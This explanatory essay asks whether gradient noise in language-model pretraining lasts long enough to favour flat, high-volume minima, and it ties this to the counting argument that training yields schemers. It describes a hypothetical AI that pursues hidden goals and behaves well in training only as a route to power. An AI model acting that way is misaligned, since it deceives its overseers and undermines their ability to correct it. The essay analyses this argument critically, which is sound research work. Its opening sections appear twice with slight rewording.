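# Does large language model pretraining run long enough for gradient noise to decide what is learned?

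## How noise in training is supposed to decide what a model learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, or weights. Developers choose a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples, and a training algorithm changes the parameters in many small steps that tend to reduce the loss. A large language model is first pretrained on a very large corpus of text. At each position in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss does not specify how the network should behave on text unlike the corpus, let alone what goals it should have, if it comes to have any. A long-standing idea in deep learning theory is that the randomness of the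 training steps determines much of what the loss leaves unspecified.

The randomness comes from stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a name used loosely here to include variants such as AdamW and Muon. At each step the algorithm draws a batch, a random sample of the training examples, and computes the gradient of the loss on that batch, which is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest. It then moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. The learning rate, $\eta$, sets how short. A batch is only a sample, so its gradient differs a little from the gradient averaged over all the data, and this difference is the gradient noise. Write $w$ for the parameters, $L$ for the loss over all the data and $\xi$ for the noise. Then one step, in the form that the Alignment Forum post *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* gives it, is

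$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla L(w_t) + \eta\, \xi_t(w_t).$$

The middle term is a steady push downhill. The last term is a random kick that averages to zero over many batches. The kicks get smaller with bigger batches and larger with a higher learning rate.

An epoch is one pass through the training data. Researchers often train image classifiers for hundreds of epochs, and the standard in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) is 300. Language models are commonly trained for only one (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2023, *Beyond Implicit Bias*). With a single epoch, the amount of text and the batch size determine the number of training steps, and so how long gradient noise has to affect what the model learns.

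### Basins, flatness and volume

*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* includes an example small enough to draw. There is one parameter, and the loss is

$$L(w) = (w+1.8)^2\,(w-1.8)^4.$$

The loss is zero at $w=-1.8$ and $w=1.8$, with a hump in between. Each minimum sits in its own basin, a region separated from the rest by higher loss. The curve is a steep parabola near $-1.8$ and has a broad, almost level floor near $1.8$. Flatness is how slowly the loss rises as one moves away from a minimum, and it is usually measured by curvature (with many parameters, the matrix of second derivatives, or Hessian). Volume is how much parameter space gives a certain behaviour at low loss. With one parameter, volume is a width. If "low" means below 0.01, the low-loss region is about 0.015 wide around the sharp minimum and about 0.33 wide around the flat one, roughly twenty times as much.

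With many parameters the widths multiply, so a minimum twice as flat along each of $N$ parameters has $2^N$ times the volume (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025, *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*). *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates that a random draw from the starting distribution of Pythia 31M, a very small language model, has about a one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ chance of behaving almost exactly like the trained network. At this scale, a slight difference in flatness per parameter can make one minimum's volume enormously larger than another's.

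Flatness and volume are different. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) points out that one large region can contain flatter and sharper spots, so the curvature where training stops doesn't reliably indicate the region's volume. Measured flatness can also change when the function does not, because in many networks multiplying one layer's weights by some factor and dividing the next layer's by the same factor leaves the function unchanged.

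The choice among low-loss networks matters because they don't all behave alike. Das and colleagues trained a small image classifier, ResNet-9, many times, varying only the scale of its random initial weights. With their plainest low-learning-rate version of SGD and batches of 128, every scale led to more than 99.5% accuracy on the training images, but average accuracy on new images ranged from 58.6% to 85.0% depending on the scale. These networks fit the training data about equally well, so something else determined which one training produced. That influence is usually called inductive bias.

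Training may favour minima that take up more volume in the loss landscape. Fan and colleagues tested this idea by training some networks on a dataset plus extra examples with wrong labels. These "poisoned" networks fit the original data too, but they do badly on new inputs, and their minima took up much less volume than the ones ordinary training finds. Larger, flatter minima are not always better, however. Fan and colleagues also trained networks on larger, correctly labelled datasets and measured the volume of their minima in the loss landscape of a small dataset. For image classification, these networks did better on new inputs, but their minima were smaller than the ones small-data training finds. Volume was therefore a fair guide to which minima training finds in image classification, but a poor guide to which ones work best on new inputs. In two toy problems, a spiral classification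 task and modular arithmetic, training on small datasets sometimes found the smaller minima, so volume didn't always predict what training finds.

### The argument, premise by premise

Applied to goals, the reasoning goes like this.

1. Several networks with different goals would fit the training data about equally well.
2. The regions of parameter space that hold these networks differ in flatness or volume.
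3. Noisy training has a stationary distribution, meaning a distribution over parameters that further training at the same settings no longer changes, and this distribution favours the flatter regions.
4. Real training gets close to that distribution.
5. So volume predicts which goals a trained network will have.

For premise 1, consider an example from *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), in which developers reward a system for collecting gold coins. A system that values gold coins would do well. So would a system that values paperclips and collects coins only because good performance now is a route to power later. Carlsmith calls the second kind of system a schemer. According to the counting argument, far more possible goals fit scheming than fit the alternatives, so training is likely to produce a schemer. This inference needs a reason to treat training as something like a random draw from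 the networks that perform well in training. *Does SGD produce deceptive alignment?* explicitly moves from what a random well-performing model is likely to be to what SGD should produce by default. A noise-driven equilibrium would justify treating training as a random draw, weighted by volume.

Premise 2 is easier to believe for accuracy than for goals. The measurements above compare networks that classify well with networks that classify badly. Networks with a particular goal, such as making paperclips, may not occupy as distinct a region of parameter space as networks that mislabel images.

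The case for premise 3 is an analogy with heat. Molecules jostle, and over time a warm system spends most of its time where there are many low-energy arrangements. *Theory of Deep Learning IIb* (2018) gives an early and plain version: gradient descent with added random noise of constant strength settles, in the long run, into the Boltzmann distribution of physics, and in high dimensions this concentrates on flat minima of large volume. Later work moved from artificial noise to the noise that batches produce, and *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) summarizes a line of papers that treat it as an effective temperature, high enough to shake the parameters out of sharp valleys. *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* (2020) has the bookkeeping. At stationarity, as much probability flows from valley 1 to valley 2 as flows back:

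$$P(V_1)\,\gamma_{12} = P(V_2)\,\gamma_{21},$$

where $\gamma_{12}$ is the rate at which runs leave valley 1 for valley 2. It follows that the probability of finding a run in a valley is proportional to the average time runs take to get out of it. Sharp valleys are quick to leave and flat ones slow, so probability piles up in the flat ones.

*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* demonstrates this in the one-parameter landscape above with 10,000 runs, started at random points between the two minima, using batches of 20 and a learning rate of 0.01. After 500 steps, nearly all of them were in the flat basin, including those that had first fallen into the sharp one. Near the minima of these toy models, the noise is proportional to the curvature, so it is stronger in the sharp basin.

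A two-parameter landscape in the same post shows that noise can do this without any hump to cross. The loss is

$$L(w_1,w_2) = (w_1^2+w_2^2)^2\,w_1^2,$$

which is zero all along the line $w_1=0$ and flattest at the origin. A run that reaches the line could in principle stay put, since the average gradient there is zero. Batch noise keeps knocking it sideways, though, and once it is off the line the slope has a component towards the origin. So the run zigzags slowly along the valley to its flattest point.

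The effect disappears if the final $w_1^2$ is replaced by $w_1^4$, because the noise then vanishes on the line and runs stay wherever they first reach it. A Bayesian posterior (the distribution that weights each parameter setting by its prior plausibility and its fit to the data) would still concentrate at the origin as data accumulate, but SGD doesn't move there.

Because of that last case, premise 3 must be stated exactly before anybody can judge premise 4. "Noise favours flat regions" is true for some kinds of noise and some landscapes. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) describes SGD's stationary distribution as still "analytically elusive", with exact solutions only for toy models. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) points out that if training ends at a certain level of sharpness, a run must sharpen or flatten depending on whether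 it began below or above that level, so the direction of change reveals little about whether noise pushes training toward flat regions.

The question here is whether premise 4 holds for language-model pretraining. Even sympathetic authors treat it with caution. Scherlis and Belrose think volume explains much of what networks learn, but say the strongest version, in which training samples from the Bayesian posterior, holds for an idealized noisy algorithm only with "unrealistically long mixing times" and is probably false for real networks. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker derive a posterior-like distribution for SGD, but it is a local steady state, adjusted for which parts of parameter space a run can reach, and they add the condition "if it exists".

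### What else could decide

Suppose pretraining stops long before noise has sorted the basins. Then something else determines which one a network ends up in.

The starting point, together with what happens early in training, may decide which minimum a run reaches. Another of the post's one-parameter landscapes, with loss $(w-w_0)^6(w+w_0)^4$, has two flat minima, one flatter than the other. No run crossed from the less flat basin to the flatter one. More runs finished in the flatter basin because it is wider and more of them had started there.

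I find this the most instructive of the toy cases, because volume predicts the outcome and noise has nothing to do with it.

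## How noise in training is supposed to decide what a model learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, or weights. To train it, developers choose a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples, and an algorithm changes the parameters in many small steps that tend to reduce the loss. Large language models are first pretrained on a very large corpus of text. At each position in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss doesn't specify how the network should behave on text unlike the corpus, let alone what goals it should have, if it comes to have any. One long-standing idea in deep learning theory is that the randomness of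 the training steps determines much of what the loss leaves open.

The randomness comes from stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a name that here also covers variants such as AdamW and Muon. At each step the algorithm draws a batch, a random sample of the training examples, and computes the gradient of the loss on that batch, which is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest. It then moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. The learning rate, $\eta$, sets how short. A batch is only a sample, so its gradient differs a little from the gradient averaged over all the data, and this difference is the gradient noise. Write $w$ for the parameters, $L$ for the loss over all the data and $\xi$ for the noise. Then one step, in the form that the Alignment Forum post *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* gives it, is

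$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla L(w_t) + \eta\, \xi_t(w_t).$$

The middle term moves the model steadily toward lower loss. The last term is random noise that averages to zero over many batches. Larger batches make this noise smaller, and a higher learning rate makes it larger.

An epoch is one pass through the training data. People who study image classifiers often train for hundreds of epochs. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) used 300 as their standard. Language models are commonly trained for only one, as Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Beyond Implicit Bias*. With one epoch, the amount of text and the batch size together determine the number of training steps, and so how long gradient noise can act on the model.

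### Basins, flatness and volume

*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* includes an example small enough to draw. There is one parameter, and the loss is

$$L(w) = (w+1.8)^2\,(w-1.8)^4.$$

The loss is zero at $w=-1.8$ and $w=1.8$, with a hump in between. Each minimum sits in its own basin, a region separated from the rest by higher loss. The curve is a steep parabola near $-1.8$ and has a broad, almost level floor near $1.8$. Flatness is how slowly the loss rises away from a minimum. The usual measure is curvature, given by the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) when there are many parameters. Volume is how much of parameter space gives a certain behaviour at low loss. With one parameter, volume is a width. If "low" means below 0.01, the low-loss region is about 0.015 wide around the sharp minimum and about 0.33 wide around the flat one, roughly a twentyfold difference.

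The volume of a minimum depends on its widths along all the parameters multiplied together. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) note in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that a minimum twice as flat along each of $N$ parameters has $2^N$ times the volume. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the chance that a random draw from the starting distribution of Pythia 31M, a very small language model, would behave almost exactly like the trained network. The chance was about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. When volumes are on this scale, a slight difference in flatness per parameter can make one minimum's volume vastly larger than another's.

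Flatness and volume are different. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) points out that one large region can contain flatter and sharper spots, so the curvature where training stops is an unreliable guide to the region's size. In many networks, one can also change the measured flatness without changing the function, by multiplying one layer's weights by some factor and dividing the next layer's by the same factor.

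Low-loss networks don't all behave alike, so it matters which one training produces. Das and colleagues trained a small image classifier, ResNet-9, many times, varying the scale of its random initial weights. With plain SGD at a low learning rate and batches of 128, every scale led to more than 99.5% accuracy on the training images, but average accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0% down to 58.6%. The networks fit the training data almost equally well, so something else determined which one training produced. That influence is usually called inductive bias.

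The volume of a minimum, meaning the size of the low-loss region around it, is one candidate for what decides whether training finds it. Fan and colleagues tested this by training some networks on a dataset plus extra examples with wrong labels. These "poisoned" networks also fit the original data but do badly on new inputs, and their minima took up much less volume than the ones ordinary training finds. But a larger volume does not always mean better performance on new inputs. Fan and colleagues also trained networks on larger, correctly labelled datasets and then measured them in the loss landscape of a small dataset. For image classification, these better networks sat in smaller regions than the networks trained on the small dataset. Volume therefore tracked fairly well which minima training finds in image classification, but it was a poor guide to which ones generalize well. In two toy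 problems, spiral classification and modular arithmetic, it sometimes failed to track which minima training finds.

### The argument, premise by premise

Applied to goals, the reasoning goes like this.

1. Several networks with different goals would fit the training data about equally well.
2. The regions of parameter space that hold these networks differ in flatness or volume.
3. Noisy training has a stationary distribution, meaning a distribution over parameters that further training at the same settings no longer changes, and this distribution favours the flatter regions.
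4. Real training gets close to that distribution.
5. So volume predicts which goals a trained network will have.

An example for premise 1 comes from *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), in which developers reward a system for collecting gold coins. A system that values gold coins would do well. So would a system that values paperclips and collects coins only because performing well now is a route to power later. Carlsmith calls such a system a schemer. The counting argument is that far more possible goals fit scheming than fit the alternatives, so training is likely to produce a schemer. This inference needs a reason to treat training as something like a random draw from the networks that perform well in training. *Does SGD produce deceptive alignment?* makes the inference explicitly, using what a random well-performing model is likely to be to predict what SGD should produce by default. A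 noise-driven equilibrium would supply the reason, with the draw weighted by volume.

Premise 2 is easier to believe for accuracy than for goals. The measurements above compare networks that classify images well with networks that classify them badly. Networks that share a goal, such as making paperclips, may not occupy as clearly defined a region of parameter space as networks that mislabel images.

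The case for premise 3 is an analogy with heat. Molecules jostle, and a warm system spends most of its time where there are many low-energy arrangements. *Theory of Deep Learning IIb* (2018) gives an early and plain version: gradient descent with added random noise of constant strength settles, in the long run, into the Boltzmann distribution of physics, and in high dimensions this concentrates on flat minima of large volume. Other work deals with the noise that batches themselves produce, and *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) summarizes papers that treat it as an effective temperature, which lets the parameters escape from sharp valleys. *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* (2020) has the bookkeeping. At stationarity, as much probability flows from valley 1 to valley 2 as flows back:

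$$P(V_1)\,\gamma_{12} = P(V_2)\,\gamma_{21},$$

where $\gamma_{12}$ is the rate at which runs leave valley 1 for valley 2. It follows that the probability of finding a run in a valley is proportional to the average time runs take to get out of it. Sharp valleys are quick to leave and flat ones slow, so probability piles up in the flat ones.

*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* shows this in the one-parameter landscape above, using 10,000 runs from random starts between the two minima, with batches of 20 and a learning rate of 0.01. Within 500 steps, almost all the runs that had fallen into the sharp basin had moved to the flat one. Near the minima of these toy models, the noise grows in proportion to the curvature, so it is stronger in the sharp basin.

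A two-parameter landscape in the same post shows that noise can do this without any hump to cross. The loss is

$$L(w_1,w_2) = (w_1^2+w_2^2)^2\,w_1^2,$$

which is zero all along the line $w_1=0$ and flattest at the origin. A run that reaches the line could in principle stay put, since the average gradient there is zero. Batch noise keeps knocking it sideways, though, and once it is off the line the slope has a component towards the origin. So the run zigzags slowly along the valley towards its flattest point.

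Replacing the final $w_1^2$ with $w_1^4$ removes the effect, because the noise then vanishes on the line and runs stay about where they first reach it. A Bayesian posterior (the distribution that weights each parameter setting by its prior plausibility and its fit to the data) would still concentrate at the origin as data accumulate, but SGD does not move there.

Because of that last case, premise 3 must be stated exactly before anyone can judge premise 4. "Noise favours flat regions" is true for some kinds of noise and some landscapes. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) describes SGD's stationary distribution as still "analytically elusive", with earlier solutions confined to toy models. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) adds that if training ends at a certain level of sharpness, whether a run sharpens or flattens depends on whether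 it began below or above that level, so the direction of change is little evidence of which regions the noise favours.

Premise 4 is the one in question for language-model pretraining, and even sympathetic authors treat it with caution. Scherlis and Belrose think volume explains a good deal about what networks learn. But they say the strongest version of this view, in which training samples from the Bayesian posterior, holds for an idealized noisy algorithm only with "unrealistically long mixing times" and is probably false for real networks. Hennick and De Baerdemacker's *Almost Bayesian* derives a posterior-like distribution for SGD, but it is a *local* steady state that takes into account which parts of parameter space a run can reach, and the paper attaches the condition "if it exists".

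### What else could decide

Suppose pretraining stops long before noise has sorted the basins. Then something else determines where a network ends up.

The starting point and what happens early in training may decide which basin a run ends in. Another of the post's one-parameter landscapes, with loss $(w-w_0)^6(w+w_0)^4$, has two flat minima, one flatter than the other. No run crossed from the less flat basin to the flatter one. More runs finished in the flatter basin because it is wider and more of them had started there. So volume can predict the outcome even when noise doesn't move runs between basins.

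Scherlis and Belrose propose a similar account for real networks, in which random initialization distributes training runs among basins roughly in proportion to their volume, and the optimizer only has to sample without bias within each basin. Premise 5 could therefore hold even if premise 4 fails, but defending it would require a claim about starting weights and architecture instead of one about temperature. The evidence that volume matters without equilibrium is mixed. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) compared gradient training with random sampling from all the networks that fit the data perfectly, using small image classifiers whose weights could only be $+1$ or $-1$. Gradient training generalized better when data were scarce, and its advantage tended to shrink as the training set grew from 30 images to 600. This trend gives some support to the volume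 hypothesis, but a pretraining corpus is vastly larger than 600 images.

The other rival view is that the path training would take without noise determines what the model learns. Vyas and colleagues contrast two accounts of batch noise. In the "fork in the road", noisy and noiseless training head for different regions and learn different functions. On the "golden path", noisy training fluctuates around the route of noiseless gradient descent, and the noise affects speed and stability but not the destination. For a quadratic loss with simple added noise, they prove that the average of many noisy runs matches the noiseless run at every step, because the gradient is linear in the parameters and noise that averages to zero cancels. Where curvature varies, the cancellation is no longer exact, and noise can bias training towards flat regions. They propose the golden path only for single-pass training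 in natural settings, and accept that it fails in some toy landscapes and when training repeats its data.

The golden path is defined by comparing runs with more and less noise. It is a further claim that noiseless paths from different starting points lead to much the same behaviour. Without that claim, the noiseless path is only the means by which the starting point influences the model's behaviour.

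### Equilibrium and path dependence

Training can stop short of equilibrium without being path dependent. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of training. In a loss landscape shaped like a long valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor, runs that start at different heights on the sides drop to the floor within a few steps and then travel down it together. They are all still far from equilibrium, but where each one started hardly matters any more.

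Conversely, a run can reach local equilibrium, where noise and the restoring slope balance within its basin, while the choice of basin still depends entirely on where training began. Only global equilibrium rules this out, because the probability of being in each basin then no longer depends on the starting point. Even then, two runs may be in different basins because their batches were drawn at random, and the learning rate and batch size still matter because they set the temperature. Carlsmith therefore separates sensitivity to the random start from sensitivity to settings such as learning rate and batch size, and separates both from the question of whether it matters that SGD must build a network bit by bit.

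The length of a run is a poor guide to whether training has erased the effect of its starting point. When Das and colleagues extended their low-learning-rate SGD runs to 5,000 epochs, the gap of 26.5 percentage points between runs with different initial weight scales barely changed. Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter, cut the gap to 4.3 points in 300 epochs at the same initial learning rate. A well-tuned SGD recipe, with a higher learning rate and weight decay (a slight shrinking of all the weights at each step), removed it in 200. The smaller gap under Adam doesn't show that those runs reached global equilibrium, because their learning rate fell throughout, so they had no single stationary distribution to approach, and because the scale of the initial weights is only one feature of a starting point.

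## What the stationary distribution is and when it favours flat regions

SGD moves in discrete steps, but most theory about where it settles approximates them as continuous motion. If the noise has a convenient form, the stationary distribution then has an exact formula, and a Gaussian integral shows that it favours flat basins. Determining how closely real training noise matches that form is harder.

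### From the update rule to a density

Let $C(w)$ be the covariance matrix of the gradient noise from a single example. It measures how much examples disagree along each direction in parameter space. Averaging over a batch of $B$ independent examples divides it by $B$. Optimizers such as AdamW also rescale the gradient, so that some parameters take longer steps than others. A matrix $M$, the preconditioner, represents this rescaling, and for plain SGD it is the identity matrix. One step is then

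$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta M \nabla L(w_t) + \eta M \xi_t, \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(\xi_t) = \frac{C(w_t)}{B}.$$

Now measure time with a clock that advances by $\eta$ at each step, so that one unit of time contains $1/\eta$ steps. Over that unit the downhill pushes add up to about $M\nabla L$. The random kicks partly cancel, but their variances add, giving a total covariance of $(\eta/B)\,MCM$. Suppose that this matrix equals $2TM$ for some number $T$. The run then approximately follows the stochastic differential equation

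$$dw = -M\nabla L(w)\,dt + \sqrt{2T}\,M^{1/2}\,dW,$$

where $W$ is Brownian motion, the continuous counterpart of a random walk. $T$ is the temperature, and it is proportional to $\eta/B$. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, use this equation for language models. It rests on three assumptions.

- **Small steps.** The slope has to stay nearly constant over one step. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, compared actual SGD with a simulated equation of this type, using more realistic noise, in networks that only multiply matrices. The simulation learned everything in 30 units of time and SGD took 200. Both learned the parts of the task in the same order, so the continuous picture can be right about the sequence of events and badly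 wrong about speed.
- **Gaussian noise.** A batch gradient is an average over many examples, so the central limit theorem makes this reasonable for large batches, provided that a few extreme examples don't dominate.
- **Noise that matches the preconditioner.** The condition $(\eta/B)\,MCM = 2TM$ requires $C$ to be proportional to the inverse of $M$. For plain SGD, the noise must therefore be equally strong in every direction and at every point. For other optimizers, the step along each direction must shrink in proportion to the variance of the noise there. AdaGrad and its relatives, which include Adam, scale steps by a square root instead, roughly the noise's standard deviation, so they don't meet the condition exactly.

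Given these assumptions, picture a very large number of runs, with density $p(w)$ in parameter space. The flow of probability at each point is

$$J = -M\,(p\,\nabla L + T\,\nabla p).$$

The first term carries runs downhill. The second spreads them from crowded places to emptier ones. The two cancel everywhere when $\nabla p / p = -\nabla L / T$, and the solution is the Gibbs density, also known as the Boltzmann distribution:

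$$p(w) \propto e^{-L(w)/T}.$$

The preconditioner has dropped out. It affects how quickly runs approach this density but leaves the density itself alone.

A probability density must also have a finite integral. In networks where one can rescale two neighbouring layers without changing the function, a low-loss region extends to infinity, so the integral of $e^{-L/T}$ may be infinite. Weight decay can make it finite. It multiplies the density by a factor that falls off with squared distance from the origin, as Larsson (2026) points out in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*. The stationary distribution of a network trained with weight decay therefore favours small weights as well as low loss.

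### The probability of a basin

To find how often runs are in basin $i$ at equilibrium, integrate the Gibbs density over it. Near a minimum $w_i$ with loss $L_i$ and Hessian $H_i$, the loss is approximately quadratic,

$$L(w) \approx L_i + \tfrac12 (w-w_i)^\top H_i\,(w-w_i),$$

so the integral is Gaussian. With $N$ parameters it comes to

$$\int_{\text{basin } i} e^{-L/T}\,dw \;\approx\; e^{-L_i/T}\,(2\pi T)^{N/2}\,(\det H_i)^{-1/2}.$$

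The factor $(2\pi T)^{N/2}$ is the same for every basin and cancels when the probabilities are normalized. What remains is

$$P_i \propto e^{-F_i/T}, \qquad F_i = L_i + \frac{T}{2}\log\det H_i.$$

$F$ is the free energy, and Zhou and colleagues derive the same expression. The second term of $F$ measures volume, because the noise spreads training runs over a width of about $\sqrt{T/h}$ along a direction with curvature $h$, and $\det H$ is the product of the curvatures over all directions.

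Suppose two basins have equal loss, and one has 10% lower curvature in 1,000 directions and the same curvature everywhere else. The difference in free energy is

$$\Delta F = \frac{T}{2}\times 1000 \times \log\frac{1}{0.9} \approx 52.7\,T,$$

so the equilibrium odds in favour of the flatter basin are $e^{52.7}$, or about $8\times10^{22}$ to 1. In any one direction the flatter basin is only about 5% wider. The odds are so extreme because a thousand such factors multiply.

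The temperature affects these odds only when the losses differ, because it sets how much extra loss a given amount of flatness can offset. Here, the two basins are equally likely if the sharper one's loss is lower by $52.7T$.

The odds are very sensitive to the size of the curvature difference. If it is 1% instead of 10%, the same 1,000 directions give odds of only about 150 to 1. If a basin is flatter in some directions and sharper in others, the contributions to $\log\det H$ can cancel. Estimating the odds therefore requires knowing how the logarithms of the curvatures add up in two basins that correspond to different behaviour, not just that the network has billions of parameters. These odds also describe runs that have had time to settle, and crossing between basins may take far longer than any training run.

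### Two different temperatures

The Gibbs density resembles a Bayesian posterior. If $L$ is the average log loss over $n$ examples and the prior over parameters is uniform, the posterior is proportional to $e^{-nL}$, which is a Gibbs density with temperature $1/n$. This resemblance has encouraged the idea that SGD approximates Bayesian inference.

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out when this is true near a single minimum. They kept the learning rate constant, so that SGD first moves towards the minimum and then bounces around it indefinitely. Besides small steps and Gaussian noise, they assumed that the noise covariance is constant near the minimum and that the loss there is quadratic, with positive curvature in every direction. They did not require the noise to match the preconditioner. The parameters then settle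 into a Gaussian cloud around the minimum, whose covariance $\Sigma$ satisfies

$$\Sigma H + H\Sigma = \frac{\eta}{B}\,C.$$

With one parameter of curvature $h$ and noise variance $c$, this gives a variance of $\eta c/(2Bh)$. The posterior on $n$ examples has variance $1/(nh)$. The two agree when

$$T_{\text{SGD}} = \frac{\eta\,c}{2B} = \frac1n.$$

With many parameters, one learning rate generally can't match the posterior in every direction at once. Mandt and colleagues show that the closest fit comes from replacing $c$ with the average noise variance per parameter. An exact fit needs a preconditioner proportional to $C^{-1}$, the same matching condition as before, but they call such full preconditioning impractical for many real problems. In a linear regression on wine-quality data, the predicted covariances closely matched those of actual SGD.

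Nothing in ordinary training makes the temperature $\eta c/(2B)$ equal $1/n$. In a toy problem where $c=1$, the batch size is 1,000 and the learning rate is 0.001, the temperature is $5\times10^{-7}$, the same as for a posterior on two million examples. It stays at that value whatever the size of the dataset, so matching a posterior on a billion examples would require a learning rate 500 times lower. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, also changes the temperature. In the calculation by Mandt and colleagues, keeping 90% of the previous step makes it ten times higher.

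The two temperatures can therefore favour different basins. In the earlier example, the toy problem's SGD temperature favours the flatter basin until the sharper one's average loss is lower by about $2.6\times10^{-5}$. A posterior on a billion examples favours the sharper basin once its average loss is lower by $5.3\times10^{-8}$. Someone who uses Bayesian results to predict what training produces would expect the sharper basin in many cases where SGD, even at equilibrium, would mostly be in the flatter one.

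Zhang, Saxe and colleagues (2018), in *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning*, similarly separate the two ideas. In their account of inference, the shortage of data plays the role of temperature, so wide but shallow minima can be the best choice when data are scarce. They separately find that SGD's noise also favours wide minima, which they attribute to how the noise is correlated.

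Mandt and colleagues' analysis is also purely local. They note that the time to leave a minimum typically grows exponentially with the height of the surrounding barrier, and they give this as a reason why the cloud around one minimum is stable.

### Why unpredictable data keep the noise alive

Everything so far assumes that noise continues at the minimum. That depends on the data.

Suppose the next word after a certain phrase is "blue" 70% of the time and "grey" otherwise. The best possible prediction gives "blue" a probability of 0.7. With one parameter $z$ for the log odds of "blue", the gradient at that prediction is $-0.3$ when the word is "blue" and $+0.7$ when it is "grey", so the average gradient is zero but the variance is $0.7\times0.3 = 0.21$. If the next word were always "blue", improving the fit would push the predicted probability towards 1, and both the gradient and its variance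 would approach zero.

Natural text resembles the first case, since a passage rarely determines its next word. A classifier that fits every training image correctly and confidently is closer to the second. A large enough network trained many times on the same corpus could also move towards the second case, because most long passages occur only once and the network could memorize what follows each one. Single-pass training largely prevents this, because the network has no chance to memorize a passage before training on it.

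Corlouer and colleagues worked out the effect of this unpredictability for deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by several weight matrices. The networks had to reproduce the outputs of a fixed "teacher" matrix, sometimes with random errors (label noise) added. Part of the gradient noise covariance comes from the mismatch between network and teacher and disappears once the network has learned the matrix. The rest comes from the label noise and can persist.

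They then followed each independent component of the teacher matrix separately. Without label noise, the stationary distribution for a component is a single point, the same one that noiseless training reaches. With label noise, it is approximately Gaussian, with a variance proportional to $\eta/B$. In their experiments, as predicted, the strength of the largest component at the end of training was concentrated at the teacher's value without label noise and spread out around it with label noise. The derivation assumes a special alignment between the network's layers and the teacher. They also suspect that SGD would eventually settle to a point even with label noise, which their stationary formula doesn't predict.

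So there is good reason to think that noise persists throughout language-model pretraining while the learning rate is above zero, but the Gibbs density also requires the noise to satisfy the matching condition. In the example with "blue" and "grey", the curvature of the loss with respect to $z$ is also 0.21, because the noise covariance $C$ equals the Hessian $H$ for the log loss when the predicted probabilities are correct. This is a standard identity in statistics. The noise is then stronger in sharp directions than in flat ones, so plain SGD violates the matching condition whenever curvature differs between directions.

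Putting $C=H$ into the equation for the cloud around a minimum gives

$$\Sigma = \frac{\eta}{2B}\,I.$$

The spread is the same in every direction, whereas under the Gibbs density it is narrower in directions of higher curvature. The average loss above the minimum is $(\eta/4B)$ times the sum of the curvatures, so runs in sharp basins have a higher average loss. Under the Gibbs density, that extra loss would be $NT/2$ in every basin. This noise therefore still penalises sharpness, but the penalty differs from the one in the free-energy formula. Real language models are only approximately calibrated and mostly aren't trained with plain SGD, so this calculation is only a rough guide to the form of the noise.

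### When the noise is uneven

If the noise varies from place to place, the temperature does too. With one parameter and a temperature $T(w)$, the stationary density becomes

$$p(w) \propto \frac{1}{T(w)}\exp\left(-\int^{w}\frac{L'(u)}{T(u)}\,du\right).$$

Corlouer and colleagues use a formula of this type for their linear networks. The factor in front makes runs collect where noise is weak, even if loss and flatness are the same everywhere. For example, if the loss is constant across a region and one half has four times the noise variance of the other, runs spend a fifth of their time in the noisier half.

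The exponential matters more. For example, two one-dimensional basins might have equal loss and a barrier between them, with 10% lower curvature in one than in the other. If the temperature is uniform, the odds favour the flatter basin by 1.05 to 1, whatever the height of the barrier, because that basin is slightly wider. If the temperature in each basin is instead proportional to its curvature, the flatter basin is 10% colder. With a barrier 20 times the temperature of the sharper basin, the odds then rise to about 10 to 1. If the flatter basin were 10% hotter instead, the odds would be about 6 to 1 in favour of the sharper one.

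The preference for flat regions can be much stronger than volume alone would suggest, or can reverse, depending on how gradient noise varies with curvature. Noise proportional to curvature is the more plausible case for the log loss near a good fit, and it agrees with the results from the one-parameter landscape in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*. Moving the two minima further apart in that landscape raised the barrier but also made the sharp minimum sharper, and runs escaped from it more easily.

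Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024) give a more general result in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*. For non-convex losses, they show that the long-run distribution of SGD resembles a Gibbs distribution whose temperature is the step size and whose energy depends on both the loss and the statistics of the noise. SGD ends up exponentially concentrated around the state of lowest energy, which need not be the state of lowest loss. This preserves much of the thermal analogy, including the exponential preference for some minima over others, but any preference for the minimum with the largest volume has to come from the noise.

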